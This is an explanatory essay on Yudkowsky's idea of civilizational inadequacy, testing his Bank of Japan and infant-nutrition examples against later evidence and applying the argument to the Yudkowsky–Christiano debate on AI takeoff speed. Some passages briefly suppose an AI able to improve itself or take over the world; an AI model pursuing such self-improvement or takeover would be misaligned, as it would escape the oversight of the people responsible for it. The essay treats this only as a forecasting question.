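# Civilizational inadequacy and whether markets can be trusted to find AI breakthroughs

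## The two views of how well societies search for large gains

Civilizational inadequacy is a society's failure to take a large available gain because of its institutions and incentives. The gain might be a cheap medical treatment, a better economic policy or a scientific method that nobody has tried. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2000s.

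The idea matters for AI because people disagree about how suddenly the technology will advance. Yudkowsky argues that heavy investment does not guarantee that anyone will find the big advances early or in small steps. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, argues that large, easy gains are rare wherever many well-funded people are looking, so AI should improve fairly smoothly. Blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains how this disagreement affects preparation for dangerous systems. Gradual progress would let people see those systems coming and study weaker ones first, while sudden progress would require any safety measures to be ready beforehand, without that practice.

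Both men start from the economic idea that people competing for a reward tend to use up the easy ways of getting it. They differ on how far this holds outside financial markets.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) distinguishes three possible meanings of "If that were a good idea, somebody would have done it already." The book is about when an individual can expect to do better than the experts or the market. MIRI's *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* states that the book is not about AI.

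A price is efficient when no one can predict whether it will rise or fall relative to what the market already expects. Take a share with a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15 and a 50 percent chance of staying where it is. The average of the possible moves is zero (0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15), so a trader who knows these odds expects no profit from buying or selling. Trading keeps the price efficient, because people would buy the share if it were too cheap and sell it short if it were too expensive. To sell short, they would borrow shares, sell them, and buy them back after the price fell. Efficiency is always relative to somebody's knowledge, since a company insider may be able to predict a move that an ordinary investor cannot.

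Houses are different, because nobody can sell short a particular house. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who believe that prices only go up, and 10,000 fund managers who expect the local industry to collapse. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up. The fund managers can refuse to buy, but they can't earn money from being right, so their knowledge does little to lower prices. Such a market is inexploitable, which means that even if it is badly arranged, no outsider can profit from knowing that it is. This is true only of overpricing, since any investor can buy a house that is clearly too cheap. A buyer in that town should therefore expect many overpriced houses and very few bargains.

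When Yudkowsky was writing, people also had no way to bet against shares in private start-ups. Color Labs, a photo-sharing company, raised $41 million while commenters on a technology forum predicted its failure. It did fail, and its team went to Apple for $7 million, but the commenters could not profit from their prediction.

Adequacy concerns results instead of prices. A system is adequate if it takes the cheap, large gains available toward a given goal. A claim of adequacy needs to include a rate, such as "adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000". Yudkowsky's example is seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment is half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, and about half of the patients tested respond. Yudkowsky's wife had a resistant form. He looked for studies of much stronger light, found none, and hung more than 100 LED bulbs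 around their apartment, after which her symptoms mostly went away.

One patient is weak evidence for a treatment, and Yudkowsky puts the odds that some researcher had already tried the same thing near even. The example is more useful for the reasoning it illustrates. He roughly estimates that 9 million Americans might benefit, at about $1,000 each. A sceptic would reply that someone would already have noticed a $9 billion market. Yudkowsky answers that medical researchers compete mainly for publications and grants, so the absence of a study is weak evidence about whether the treatment works.

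Yudkowsky did not expect to get rich from the bulbs, either. A system can be both inadequate and inexploitable, and he thinks the worst failures are usually both. His best-known example is the Bank of Japan's monetary policy. Everyone inside the system already competes hard for whatever it rewards, so an outsider with a better idea still has to compete with them for grants and journal space.

This position is narrower than general contempt for institutions. Yudkowsky warns that anyone can invent an inadequacy argument about almost anything, and that finding one foolish practice does not establish that large gains are available. In the book he argues against what he calls modesty, which the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, describes as the habit of assuming that a person who expects to beat usual practice is probably deluded.

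### When people leave a gain alone

On the economic view, if a large gain were easy to see and obtain, someone would already have taken it. The usual example is a $20 bill on a busy pavement, which someone would soon pick up. Alexander offers a better example for technology, a company that designs excellent products but has never had a sales department. When the chief executive opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions of units. The jump looks like a sudden breakthrough to outsiders, but it is possible only because the chief executive ignored an obvious source of profit for years, and competition makes such neglect rare.

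How rare large neglected gains are depends on how many people are looking for them. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expects things that people have spent little money on to be easier to improve than things they have spent a lot on. So he can accept that large neglected gains exist in an area of research where few people work and still doubt that many remain in a crowded field.

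A simple condition covers both views. A searcher (a company, a laboratory, a single scientist) leaves a gain alone when

share × judged chance × value < cost

Here the value is the gain's total worth to everyone, the share is the fraction of that value the searcher would keep, the judged chance is the searcher's estimate of the probability of success, and the cost is the price of trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new research method would be worth $1 billion, costs $20 million to try, and has a true chance of success of 50 percent.

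| Situation | Share kept | Judged chance | Expected reward | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reward, sound judgment | 10% | 50% | $50 million | $20 million | Try it |
| Small share | 1% | 50% | $5 million | $20 million | Leave it |
| Low judged chance | 10% | 10% | $10 million | $20 million | Leave it |

The attempt is a bargain for society in every row, since $20 million buys an even chance at $1 billion, but the reasons for missing it differ. A searcher who would keep only 1 percent of the gain knows that the method will probably work but has no reason to pay for it. Adding more searchers changes nothing if each of them would also keep 1 percent. Someone has to raise that share, for example with a patent or a prize, or a funder has to care about the billion dollars for its own sake.

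When searchers underestimate the chance of success, the reward is already large enough and the problem is their mistaken belief. Having many searchers helps a great deal, because only one needs to put the chance above 20 percent and be able to raise $20 million. It helps much less if they all trained in the same places, read the same papers and make the same error. The dispute about AI is difficult here because an investment boom raises the rewards and brings in more people but may not correct a belief that the whole field shares.

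The earlier examples also fit the condition, since the buyer of an underpriced share keeps nearly all of the gain and the fund manager who foresees a fall in house prices keeps none. Sometimes the gain is too small to bother with. During the 2016 US presidential election, one American betting market gave Hillary Clinton a 60 percent chance while a larger foreign one gave her 80 percent. Yudkowsky considered buying the cheaper bet and calculated that, after fees, taxes and an $850 limit, he could expect to make little more than $30. Anyone who claims that a society has missed a large gain therefore has to count all the expense and effort of taking it, including what is easy to overlook afterwards.

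### The continuity argument

Christiano applied the economic view to AI in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). "Takeoff" usually means the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. Intuitively, his argument for continuity is that a cruder version of a thing is easier to build, and a cruder version of very powerful AI would matter almost as much. The full argument has four premises.

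1. For most things that people build, a slightly worse version is easier to make than the thing itself.
2. A slightly worse version of very powerful AI would be almost as useful, and would have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. Many people will see very powerful AI coming, expect to profit from it, and spend heavily on building it.
4. When many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is both easier and almost as good, someone will build the worse version first.

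It follows that slightly weaker AI will have changed the world a great deal before very powerful AI arrives, and that progress will come in modest steps. Christiano also made this argument in terms of money. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half that sum, train an AI that could only transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits.

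The inadequacy argument is an objection to premise 3. According to *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a digest of the two men's discussions, Yudkowsky thinks Christiano assumes that the path to very powerful AI will be widely known, that people will recognize it as profitable, and that nearly all the major players will invest heavily in it. In terms of the condition above, that requires a large share and a sound judged chance. Yudkowsky doubts that either can be relied on. If he is right, premise 4 can be true and still not apply, because too few people were trying to build the relevant thing.

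Premise 2 also faces the objection that some technologies do very little until they pass a threshold, however well people search for improvements. Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his argument. He thinks the best case against him is the comparison of chimpanzees with humans, who have similar brains but different effects on the planet. He replies that evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science or build technology, whereas AI developers will be selecting for usefulness all along. Alexander's company without a sales department illustrates this reply.

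*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a critical essay, questions whether developers aim at the right target. AI researchers have mostly worked toward narrow stand-ins for intelligence, such as scores on particular tasks. The essay describes Christiano's assumption of direct optimization as "load bearing" and little discussed. This objection starts from the evolutionary comparison, but it also weakens premise 3. Thousands of people can compete fiercely for benchmark scores and still neglect a change that would make their systems far more useful, much as the researchers in Yudkowsky's lamp example compete for publications and leave a treatment untested.

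Christiano made his prediction testable by specifying that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100 percent. The outcome he expects is commonly called "slow takeoff", although it is slow only compared with the alternative.

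A comment in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows what the test implies about AI, assuming that AI can do anything people can, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, because the total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1 percent of human output, so the total rose from about 101 to 200 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a doubling. Christiano's prediction therefore just holds. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125 percent of human output. In the four years before that, AI has added only about an eighth to the economy, so the prediction fails. Under these assumptions,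 the prediction holds only if AI output grows no faster than about threefold a year.

Christiano has never treated the matter as settled, and puts the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30 percent. The test can't be used to settle it yet, because neither doubling has happened. Premise 3 is easier to check, because the history of technology includes many gains that people took early, late or not at all.

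One common way to measure such a gain is by the size of the jump it produced. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend, and states its size in years of progress at the old rate. If a score had been rising by 2 points a year and one new system added 20 points, the jump would be worth ten years. A jump alone does not prove that anyone had been negligent, because the necessary computers may have only just become affordable, or one company may have decided to spend far more than anybody had before. A society can also miss a gain for decades and then adopt it too gradually to produce a jump.

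The size of the gain therefore has to be considered together with the opportunities people had and the reasons they passed them up. Four questions cover this for each case:

1. How large was the gain, compared with the earlier trend and with the cost of getting it?
2. Who could have taken it sooner, with the knowledge and money of the time?
3. Why did they not take it? They may have stood to keep too little of the value, judged the chance of success too low, or faced a cost that really was too high.
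4. How does each side read the result, and does either reading depend on facts that only became clear afterwards?

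## The founding examples: Japanese monetary policy and infant nutrition

*Inadequate Equilibria* bases much of its argument on the Bank of Japan's reluctance to create more money before 2013 and on an intravenous feed that damaged the livers of American infants. Yudkowsky uses these cases to illustrate three causes of inadequacy. Both situations have since changed enough for us to check his explanations against what happened.

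### Three causes of inadequacy

Sometimes the people who make a decision are not the ones who benefit from it. Yudkowsky used to cite infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in a patient's large veins. These infections killed about 60,000 Americans a year, and a five-item checklist, with steps as simple as hand washing, cut them by half or more. Hospitals were slow to adopt it because they gained little from preventing the deaths. Infections later fell by 43 percent, probably in part because a new law gave hospitals a larger share of the benefit by tying federal payments to reducing infections.

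In other cases somebody knows the answer but can't pass it on credibly. Economists illustrate this with used cars. A seller knows a car is sound and worth $10,000, but a buyer who fears a hidden fault will offer only $8,000. Some honest sellers then withdraw, which raises the share of bad cars on the market and justifies the buyers' fear. A doctor who warns about a dangerous treatment has a similar problem, because politicians and the public hear many warnings and cannot easily tell which are right.

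The remaining cause is a stable arrangement that nobody gains by leaving on their own, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Buyers and sellers use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because the other group is there. They might all prefer a better site, but whoever moved first would find it empty. Similarly, universities favor researchers who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers send those journals their best work, which keeps the journals prestigious even if their standards are poor or their prices high.

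Yudkowsky thinks failures last longest when several of these causes combine. He imagines researchers who will take on any project that earns two citations per day of work, and funders who will pay for anything that brings them enough prestige per dollar. A project that would save many lives but earn few citations and little prestige goes undone. If the funders cared only about saving lives, one altruistic researcher could apply for the money and do the work. But when both groups have the wrong incentives, a lone altruist in either group can't find a partner in the other. This suggests checking a diagnosis afterwards by counting how many things had to change before the problem went away.

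### The Bank of Japan

Japan's economy grew slowly after a property and stock market bubble burst in the early 1990s, and prices stagnated or fell for years. Yudkowsky believed the central bank had cost the country trillions of dollars by creating far too little money.

Employers rarely cut wages, so when total spending in an economy stagnates, companies tend to hire fewer people and leave machines idle. A central bank can raise spending by lowering short-term interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper. Once those rates reach zero, it needs other methods, such as buying government bonds with newly created money. Japan's experience fits this account. Kazuo Ueda, who became governor of the Bank of Japan in 2023, pointed out in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* (2024) that the yen value of everything Japan produced in a year rose by only 4 percent in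 total between 2000 and 2019.

A friend of Yudkowsky's objected that Japan had other problems, including an aging population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation. The slump was also milder than it looked, because the working-age population was falling. From 1992 to 2007, output per working-age adult grew by about 1.4 percent a year in Japan and 2.0 percent in the United States.

Yudkowsky took the criticism mainly from the economist and blogger Scott Sumner, and later found that Nobel laureates had made similar complaints. Ben Bernanke, who went on to run the US central bank, had written about the Bank of Japan's mistakes, and Japanese governments had pressed the Bank to create more money. Yudkowsky thought an amateur like him could tell which side of an existing dispute among experts was right, which takes much less skill than joining the dispute.

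A trader who agreed with Sumner could not profit from that view, because other investors also expected the policy to hurt Japanese companies and share prices were already low. Selling those shares would not have changed the policy either, because only the Bank controlled the supply of yen. The Bank's governors would have earned no bonus for changing the policy, even if the economy had grown by a trillion dollars as a result.

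The central bankers did have reputations to protect. Scott Alexander illustrates their position in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) with made-up scores for how a central banker would feel about each outcome.

| Policy | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Create little money | +10 | 0 |
| Create a lot of money | +10 | −10 |

Other central bankers regard tight money as responsible, so they forgive its failures. Suppose a governor thinks the economy has a 30 percent chance of booming with tight money and a 60 percent chance with loose money. The governor gains 10 points from a boom under either policy, loses 10 if loose money fails, and loses nothing if tight money fails. Tight money is then worth 3 points to the governor (0.3 × 10), and loose money is worth 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). The governor therefore keeps money tight, despite believing that this halves the country's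 chance of a boom.

The policy changed in 2013, after Shinzo Abe had campaigned on monetary policy and become prime minister. Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank set out to double the money supply by buying bonds. Inflation-adjusted output, which had been falling, then grew by 2.3 percent. Yudkowsky took this as strong confirmation, but it was weaker than he thought because the government was also using its budget to support the economy. Ueda partly credits the recovery to that support and to better conditions abroad.

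Better estimates came a decade later. A paper by Bank staff found that the program had raised output by as much as 1.8 percent on average between April 2013 and early 2024, and inflation by as much as 0.7 percentage points, according to the Japan Times (2024). In December 2024 the Bank of Japan (2024) completed a broad review of its policies during the long period of low inflation since the late 1990s. In the review, the Bank estimated the effect on output at 1.3 to 1.8 percent, according to Reuters journalist Leika Kihara. It also estimated that it had lowered long-term interest rates by about one percentage point since 2016, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024).

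These figures allow a rough test of the claim about trillions of dollars. If a similar program would have had a similar effect from 2000 onward, thirteen years of delay cost Japan between 17 and 23 percent of one year's output, or about $1 trillion for an economy of roughly $5 trillion. That is a very large loss, but it is at or below the bottom of Yudkowsky's range. The estimate is uncertain because economists have to simulate a Japan without the program, and here the Bank was judging its own work. An earlier program might also have done less good, since Japan was still recovering from a banking crisis around 2000.

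The program did much less for inflation. Kihara and Yamazaki (2024), in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, report that the Bank concluded the program was not effective enough to keep inflation at its 2 percent target. Ueda gives two reasons. As companies tried to hire more people, women and older people took jobs, which kept wages from rising much. Companies and households had also become used to prices and wages that barely moved, and this changed only after the pandemic, when imports became much more expensive. So Japan's problem was harder to fix than "print more money" implies.

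The purchases also distorted the market for Japanese government bonds, more than half of which the Bank owned by September 2024. Arab News' *Economists see BOJ’s policy review as insufficient* (2024) reports criticism that the Bank had not analyzed such side effects properly. Ueda thinks the overall effect has been positive so far but warns that the harm could still grow.

On balance, the evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that the Bank could have done better, but not his impression that the remedy was simple. Of his three causes, the evidence favors decision-makers' lack of a personal stake in the outcome. The experts had already made their case in public, and nobody had to reorganize the economics profession. An election gave a politician a personal stake, a new governor took over, and the Bank changed course within weeks.

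That remedy has a drawback, because countries make their central banks independent to stop politicians from creating money to win elections. The same independence allowed the Bank of Japan to resist governments that were probably right. A society might reasonably accept some mistakes of this kind to avoid high inflation, in which case the missed trillion dollars is partly the result of a sensible rule.

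### Intravenous feeding for infants

About 1,000 American babies a year are born with short bowel syndrome, which prevents them from absorbing enough food. Doctors feed them through a vein until their intestines grow and heal, and about two-thirds develop liver disease as a result. Since 1961 the fat in the feed had come from soybean oil. The feed's designers matched the total amount of fat in breast milk but not the kinds of fat. Soybean oil contains a lot of omega-6 fat and lacks the omega-3 fats that the body needs most. The body can make some of these from other fats, but too much omega-6 slows the process.

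A feed called Omegaven uses fish oil, which supplies those omega-3 fats directly. In the trial that Yudkowsky cites, doctors gave it to 42 infants who had already developed liver damage on soybean oil. Three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 infants who stayed on soybean oil, 12 died and six needed transplants. The rate of death or transplant was 10 percent with fish oil and 37 percent with soybean oil.

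The gap is large, but the trial was not randomized. The doctors compared the infants on fish oil with earlier patients, and hospital care may have improved in between. The infants on fish oil also received less fat per day, and a lower dose may protect the liver whichever oil is used. Alexander overstates the result when he claims in his review that the right feed makes the deaths disappear.

Even so, a promising treatment for dying infants seems to warrant quick action. Yudkowsky describes what discouraged each group that might have acted.

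| Who could have acted | What discouraged them | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Journals and universities reward new discoveries more than large trials that confirm old ones | A stable arrangement nobody can leave alone |
| The manufacturer | US approval is slow and expensive, and there are few patients | The decider gains little |
| Doctors and hospitals | Using an unapproved feed could cost a doctor's job or bring a lawsuit | The decider gains little |
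| Parents and specialists | Their warning sounds like many less reliable ones | Knowledge that cannot be credibly passed on |
| Voters and politicians | Voters avoid reformers who they think cannot win | A stable arrangement nobody can leave alone |

If two-thirds of 1,000 infants need the product each year and each treatment brings in $10,000 (an invented price), the manufacturer's sales come to about $6.7 million a year. A company that spent $50 million on trials and an application would need more than seven years of sales to recover the money, even if production cost nothing. Families would value the treatment at far more than its price, but the company could keep only a small part of that value.

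For some years, US rules made matters worse. Yudkowsky reports that in 2012 only Boston Children's Hospital could supply Omegaven, the fish-oil feed, in the United States, and that nobody could legally sell it across state lines. Some parents drove for hours every month to collect it. By 2016, long after European regulators had approved Omegaven, a doctor could apply for an emergency permit to import it, but only for a child who already had liver damage.

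In July 2018, nine years after the trial appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven for children who already had liver disease from intravenous feeding, but not for preventing the disease. The evidence again came from small studies that compared treated children with earlier patients.

The approval undercuts part of Yudkowsky's explanation. A character in his book argues that even a large, convincing trial would not have solved the problem, because so much else was broken. No such trial took place, and neither the journals nor the voting system had to change. A manufacturer applied for approval, and the regulator accepted modest evidence. This fits an earlier suggestion by a reader commenting on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that the company's decision not to seek US approval was probably the biggest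 single obstacle.

Both of Yudkowsky's main cases therefore had fewer obstacles than he described, and the important obstacle in both was that whoever made the decision gained little. The infant nutrition case still shows a serious failure, since children died while an existing product was hard to get. But it would not surprise someone with Christiano's view, because few people were looking for improvements in such a small market, and those few had little money to gain.

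### Whether the theory explains too much

Yudkowsky warns about invented arguments for inadequacy. A careless person, he writes, will find inadequacy every time, "whether or not it's there," which he compares to being blind. This warning applies to his own three causes, which are broad enough to fit almost any disappointing institution. He also calls the Bank of Japan a cherry-picked example, which limits what it can show about institutions in general. Estimating how often institutions miss large gains would require choosing them without knowing how well they had done.

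Yudkowsky describes one of his own false alarms. Physicists were searching for the Higgs boson, a particle their theory predicted, and had ruled out 90 percent of the places where it could be. He suspected that modern theoretical physics had become unreliable and bet $25 that they would never find it. They found it in the remaining 10 percent. He advises making such bets often and changing one's mind sharply after losing.

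He also proposes testing each explanation by what else it predicts. The long monthly drives to Boston count against the cynical explanation that infants died because their parents did not really care, since few such parents would have made unusual efforts to save them. The same test applies to Yudkowsky's explanations. If the voting system had been keeping the old feed in use, the FDA would probably not have approved a new one while the voting system stayed the same.

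Aaronson admires the book but doubts that most failures need such elaborate explanations. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he eventually reached one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. He calls such a person an "empty skull." If he is right, many failures come from one person's stubbornness, and replacing that person with someone sensible would fix them.

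The change of governor in Japan gives Aaronson's explanation some support, but his explanation does not account for why the same mistake would recur under different people. Yudkowsky says the European Central Bank was making a similar mistake in 2015. If he is right, the behavior had more to do with how central bankers judge one another than with who held the job in Tokyo. Bad incentives can also explain why stubborn officials stay in their jobs, since their superiors may lose nothing by keeping them.

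### Whether to defer to experts

Other critics worry less about institutions than about readers of the theory, who may learn to explain away expert opinion and become more confident in their own mistakes. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that a person should nearly always believe what the relevant experts believe, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally well-informed person.

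Gregory Lewis begins with two equally capable people who have seen the same evidence. One thinks a tree is 80 percent likely to be an oak, and the other thinks 40 percent. An outsider who knew nothing else would settle on 60 percent, and Lewis argues that the two of them should do the same, because neither has any reason to think the other is the one who is mistaken. Averaging more guesses reduces the error further if people's errors are independent. The average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

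That arithmetic depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a hundred people each make a random error of about 20 and share an error of 10. Averaging reduces the random part to about 2 but leaves the shared error at 10. Yudkowsky's theory is largely about where to expect shared errors. Central bankers who all fear the same criticism may err in the same direction, and consulting more of them would not correct the error.

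Lewis replies that finding a bias in the experts is not enough. The critic also has to be less biased, and even then the experts may be more accurate because they know so much more. He adds that people known for being right against the experts are, as far as he can see, right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. Given that record, a good contrarian's opinion is a reason to re-examine a question but a poor reason to overrule the experts.

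Lewis even has support from Sumner, the economist on whom Yudkowsky relied. Lewis quotes Sumner as saying that economists like himself should argue for their own theories, but that one who became dictator should carry out the policy most economists favor. Sumner saw no objective reason to prefer his own view to that of a rival such as Paul Krugman.

If everyone deferred to the experts, nobody would correct them. In simulations by a reader who responded to Lewis, people guess the weight of a cow one after another, each combining their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more they rely on the average, the more slowly the group approaches the right answer. Lewis proposes that people report two opinions, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also considers everybody else's. They can publish the first so that others learn from it, and act on the second.

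Alexander accepts most of Yudkowsky's account of institutions but finds his attack on modesty disappointing. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people achieving great things. Alexander answers that modesty is meant to prevent disasters. His father, for example, found every time-share sales pitch convincing and avoided buying one only by remembering that other buyers regretted it. Alexander compares the book to financial advice meant only for Warren Buffett, which may be excellent for the right reader, though most people who think they are that reader are wrong.

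Yudkowsky's best defense is that he expects people to beat the experts only rarely. He suggests most people will substantially improve on their civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and only after years of work. About once a year they might combine existing ideas into something better for their own use, as he did with the lamps. They can pick a side in a dispute between experts far more often.

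Judging by the two main cases, there is less disagreement than the arguments suggest. In Japan, many academic economists opposed the central bankers, so anyone who wanted to defer to experts still had to choose between them. Specialists in Boston and regulators in Europe supported the infants' feed. Neither case required an amateur to discover something that no expert knew. The examples therefore lend little support to the much more ambitious claim that an entire field has overlooked a major advance in its own subject.

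The two examples are also an awkward guide to AI because the incentives differ. A Japanese central banker gained almost nothing from a stronger economy, and a drug company could earn only a little from a treatment for several hundred infants a year. A company that builds a much better AI system can sell it to millions of people and keep much of the reward. Anyone who expects AI developers to miss large gains therefore has to explain why those developers would fail to see or believe in something that could make them rich.

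## How the argument is used against smooth AI progress, and the replies

Yudkowsky gave his explanation in September 2021, in a series of text chats with Christiano. In the first, he read Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds and typed objections as he went. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, joined a later chat.

Yudkowsky's central complaint was that Christiano's argument assumes a world without secrets. He took the word from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that people could find out but few know yet. If the best route to very powerful AI is a secret, one company could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. Yudkowsky has written fiction about a society where this could not happen. Its investors would have calculated the profits from vaccine factories and built them before Covid-19 appeared. Nobody on Earth did this, and he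 saw no reason to expect more foresight about AI.

### Markets that react late

While the two men were talking, share prices fell on fears about Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer. Yudkowsky had read about the company's troubles several weeks earlier. He thought investors had also been slow to react to Covid-19 and to the bad mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter. If even financial markets react late and abruptly, he argued, nobody can count on a few AI companies to invest wisely enough for the technology's effects to arrive early and smoothly.

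Christiano looked up the figures and found that the market had dropped 1.5 percent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after falling 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that 2 percent was close to noise and said he had meant the larger swings in investments more closely tied to Evergrande.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that efficient prices need not move smoothly. Suppose traders think a company has a 30 percent chance of collapsing, which would cut its share price by $10. The price should already be $3 lower. If the company then collapses, the price falls by the other $7 in a day, even though nobody made a mistake. Technology also changes more slowly than prices, since traders can change a price in seconds but engineers need months or years to improve a product. Cases where markets reacted late are therefore weak evidence about how smoothly AI will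 improve, though they do support the more limited point that thousands of well-paid people can misjudge the same risk together.

### Having most of the ideas

Christiano's argument also requires a slightly worse version of very powerful AI to be almost as useful. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses the ideas that go into a technology with the effects it has. A system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas its successor needs and still have less than a tenth of the successor's effect on the world. He asked where to find the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He also said that nobody launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth as many transactions.

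He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, they grow to about 22 billion. A 0.2 percent difference in the design therefore determines whether a pile of uranium works as a reactor.

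Christiano replied that his claim was about performance, and that he had no strong view about what share of the ideas an earlier system would contain. He expected that several years before an AI could improve itself to vastly superhuman ability in a day, another AI could do it in a month, and would therefore get there first. He guessed that the time AI needs for this might halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needs two years would appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system would come first but doubted that it would come even two years earlier.

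The business examples do not help Yudkowsky much. A shop that is 95 percent as good as Amazon may have few customers because they can all use Amazon instead, so its market value is a poor measure of its quality. The chain reaction is a more serious objection, because it shows that gradual improvement in a design can produce an abrupt change in its effects. Whether AI has such a threshold depends on how AI works, so it can't be settled by judging how good or bad institutions are.

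### Regulation and the missing products

Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI would earn enough to attract as many investors as Christiano expects. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, he said, but a company then waits years for permission to sell it. A car that drives itself well in 99 percent of situations is almost worthless on existing roads. It could work in a new city designed around it, but planning rules prevent anyone from building one. In his view, the economy has come to reward only improvements big enough to get around the rules. He gave the example of digital money, where regulators stopped the early currency e-gold but could not stop Bitcoin.

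On this account, investors might see the technology coming and still have no reason to fund the intermediate stages, because regulation would remove the value of every AI system except one powerful enough to ignore the law.

Christiano answered that he expected rapid growth to begin in factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips rather than in housing and health care. He thought it unlikely that every country would block all four. Cotra pointed out that Google already used machine learning to manage work on its computers. Programmers were also starting to use Codex, an OpenAI system that writes code, without asking a regulator. Yudkowsky accepted that software was relatively free of regulation, and said that if he had to bet on a product's income jumping suddenly, he would choose one of that kind.

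His objection therefore counts more against Christiano's forecast about world output than against the claim that AI will improve in modest steps. AI developers can sell software and use AI in their own research long before AI is allowed to build houses.

### Where easy gains remain

Christiano's main defense was that the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI system that only starts working once somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he thought it rare at the frontier, where the teams already know the standard techniques.

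He argued that large jumps come when an area first attracts large investments, as he thought had recently happened with Go-playing programs. He expected AI developers to have invested trillions of dollars in total before their systems could threaten the world, which would make a similar jump much harder.

Yudkowsky replied that money concentrates in the popular part of a field, while important inventions often appear outside it. In 1903 the world spent a great deal on transportation, but hardly any of it on machines like the Wright brothers' airplane. Likewise, only a small part of military research before the atomic bomb concerned nuclear physics.

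Christiano thought both cases fitted his view. The Wright brothers' airplane needed many improvements before it mattered much, which was why so few people had worked on it. The country that built the bomb accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and it spent tens of billions of dollars on the project. He estimated that the Americans would have needed a few more years and about as much money again before nuclear weapons destroyed much more per dollar than conventional ones.

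### New methods usually start out worse

Christiano also expects people to notice a rival method before it overtakes the established one, because most new methods start out performing worse, as early cars, digital computers and solar panels did. He said people in a small field may ignore the new method until it outperforms the old one, but in a large field they usually start investing heavily well before then.

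Suppose an established method scores 100 and improves by 10 percent a year, while a new method scores 10 and doubles every year.

| Year | Established method | New method | Growth in the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 40 | 10% |
| 3 | 133 | 80 | 10% |
| 4 | 146 | 160 | 20% |
| 5 | 161 | 320 | 100% |

Anyone who tracks both methods can predict by year 2 that the new one will take the lead in year 4, but someone who watches only the best score gets almost no warning. By year 5, that score is about seven years ahead of its old trend. So a new method can improve steadily and still produce a discontinuity in the best score, which will surprise people more if they weren't watching the method before it took the lead.

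In the comments, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, used horses to make a similar point. Breeders spent thousands of years trying to produce faster horses, and the quickest can now run at about 55 miles an hour. An investor who had forecast transport from progress in the speed of horses would have missed the car and the airplane. Christiano answered that cars replaced horses slowly, after years in which most cars were bad.

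Another commenter thought a poor start could make the later change sharper. While a method performs badly, few people work on it, so many easy improvements may remain when investment arrives. Christiano's reply depends on investors funding the method early enough for those improvements to be used up before it takes the lead. Investors may do this in a large industry, but that is a claim about their behavior and could be wrong.

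### How far apart the two men are

Christiano accepts that companies sometimes miss opportunities. He admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder with the chip maker Nvidia. He also accepts that an obscure technology sometimes unexpectedly overtakes the best existing one. But he thinks this is less common than Yudkowsky does, and that it accounts for only a small part of progress.

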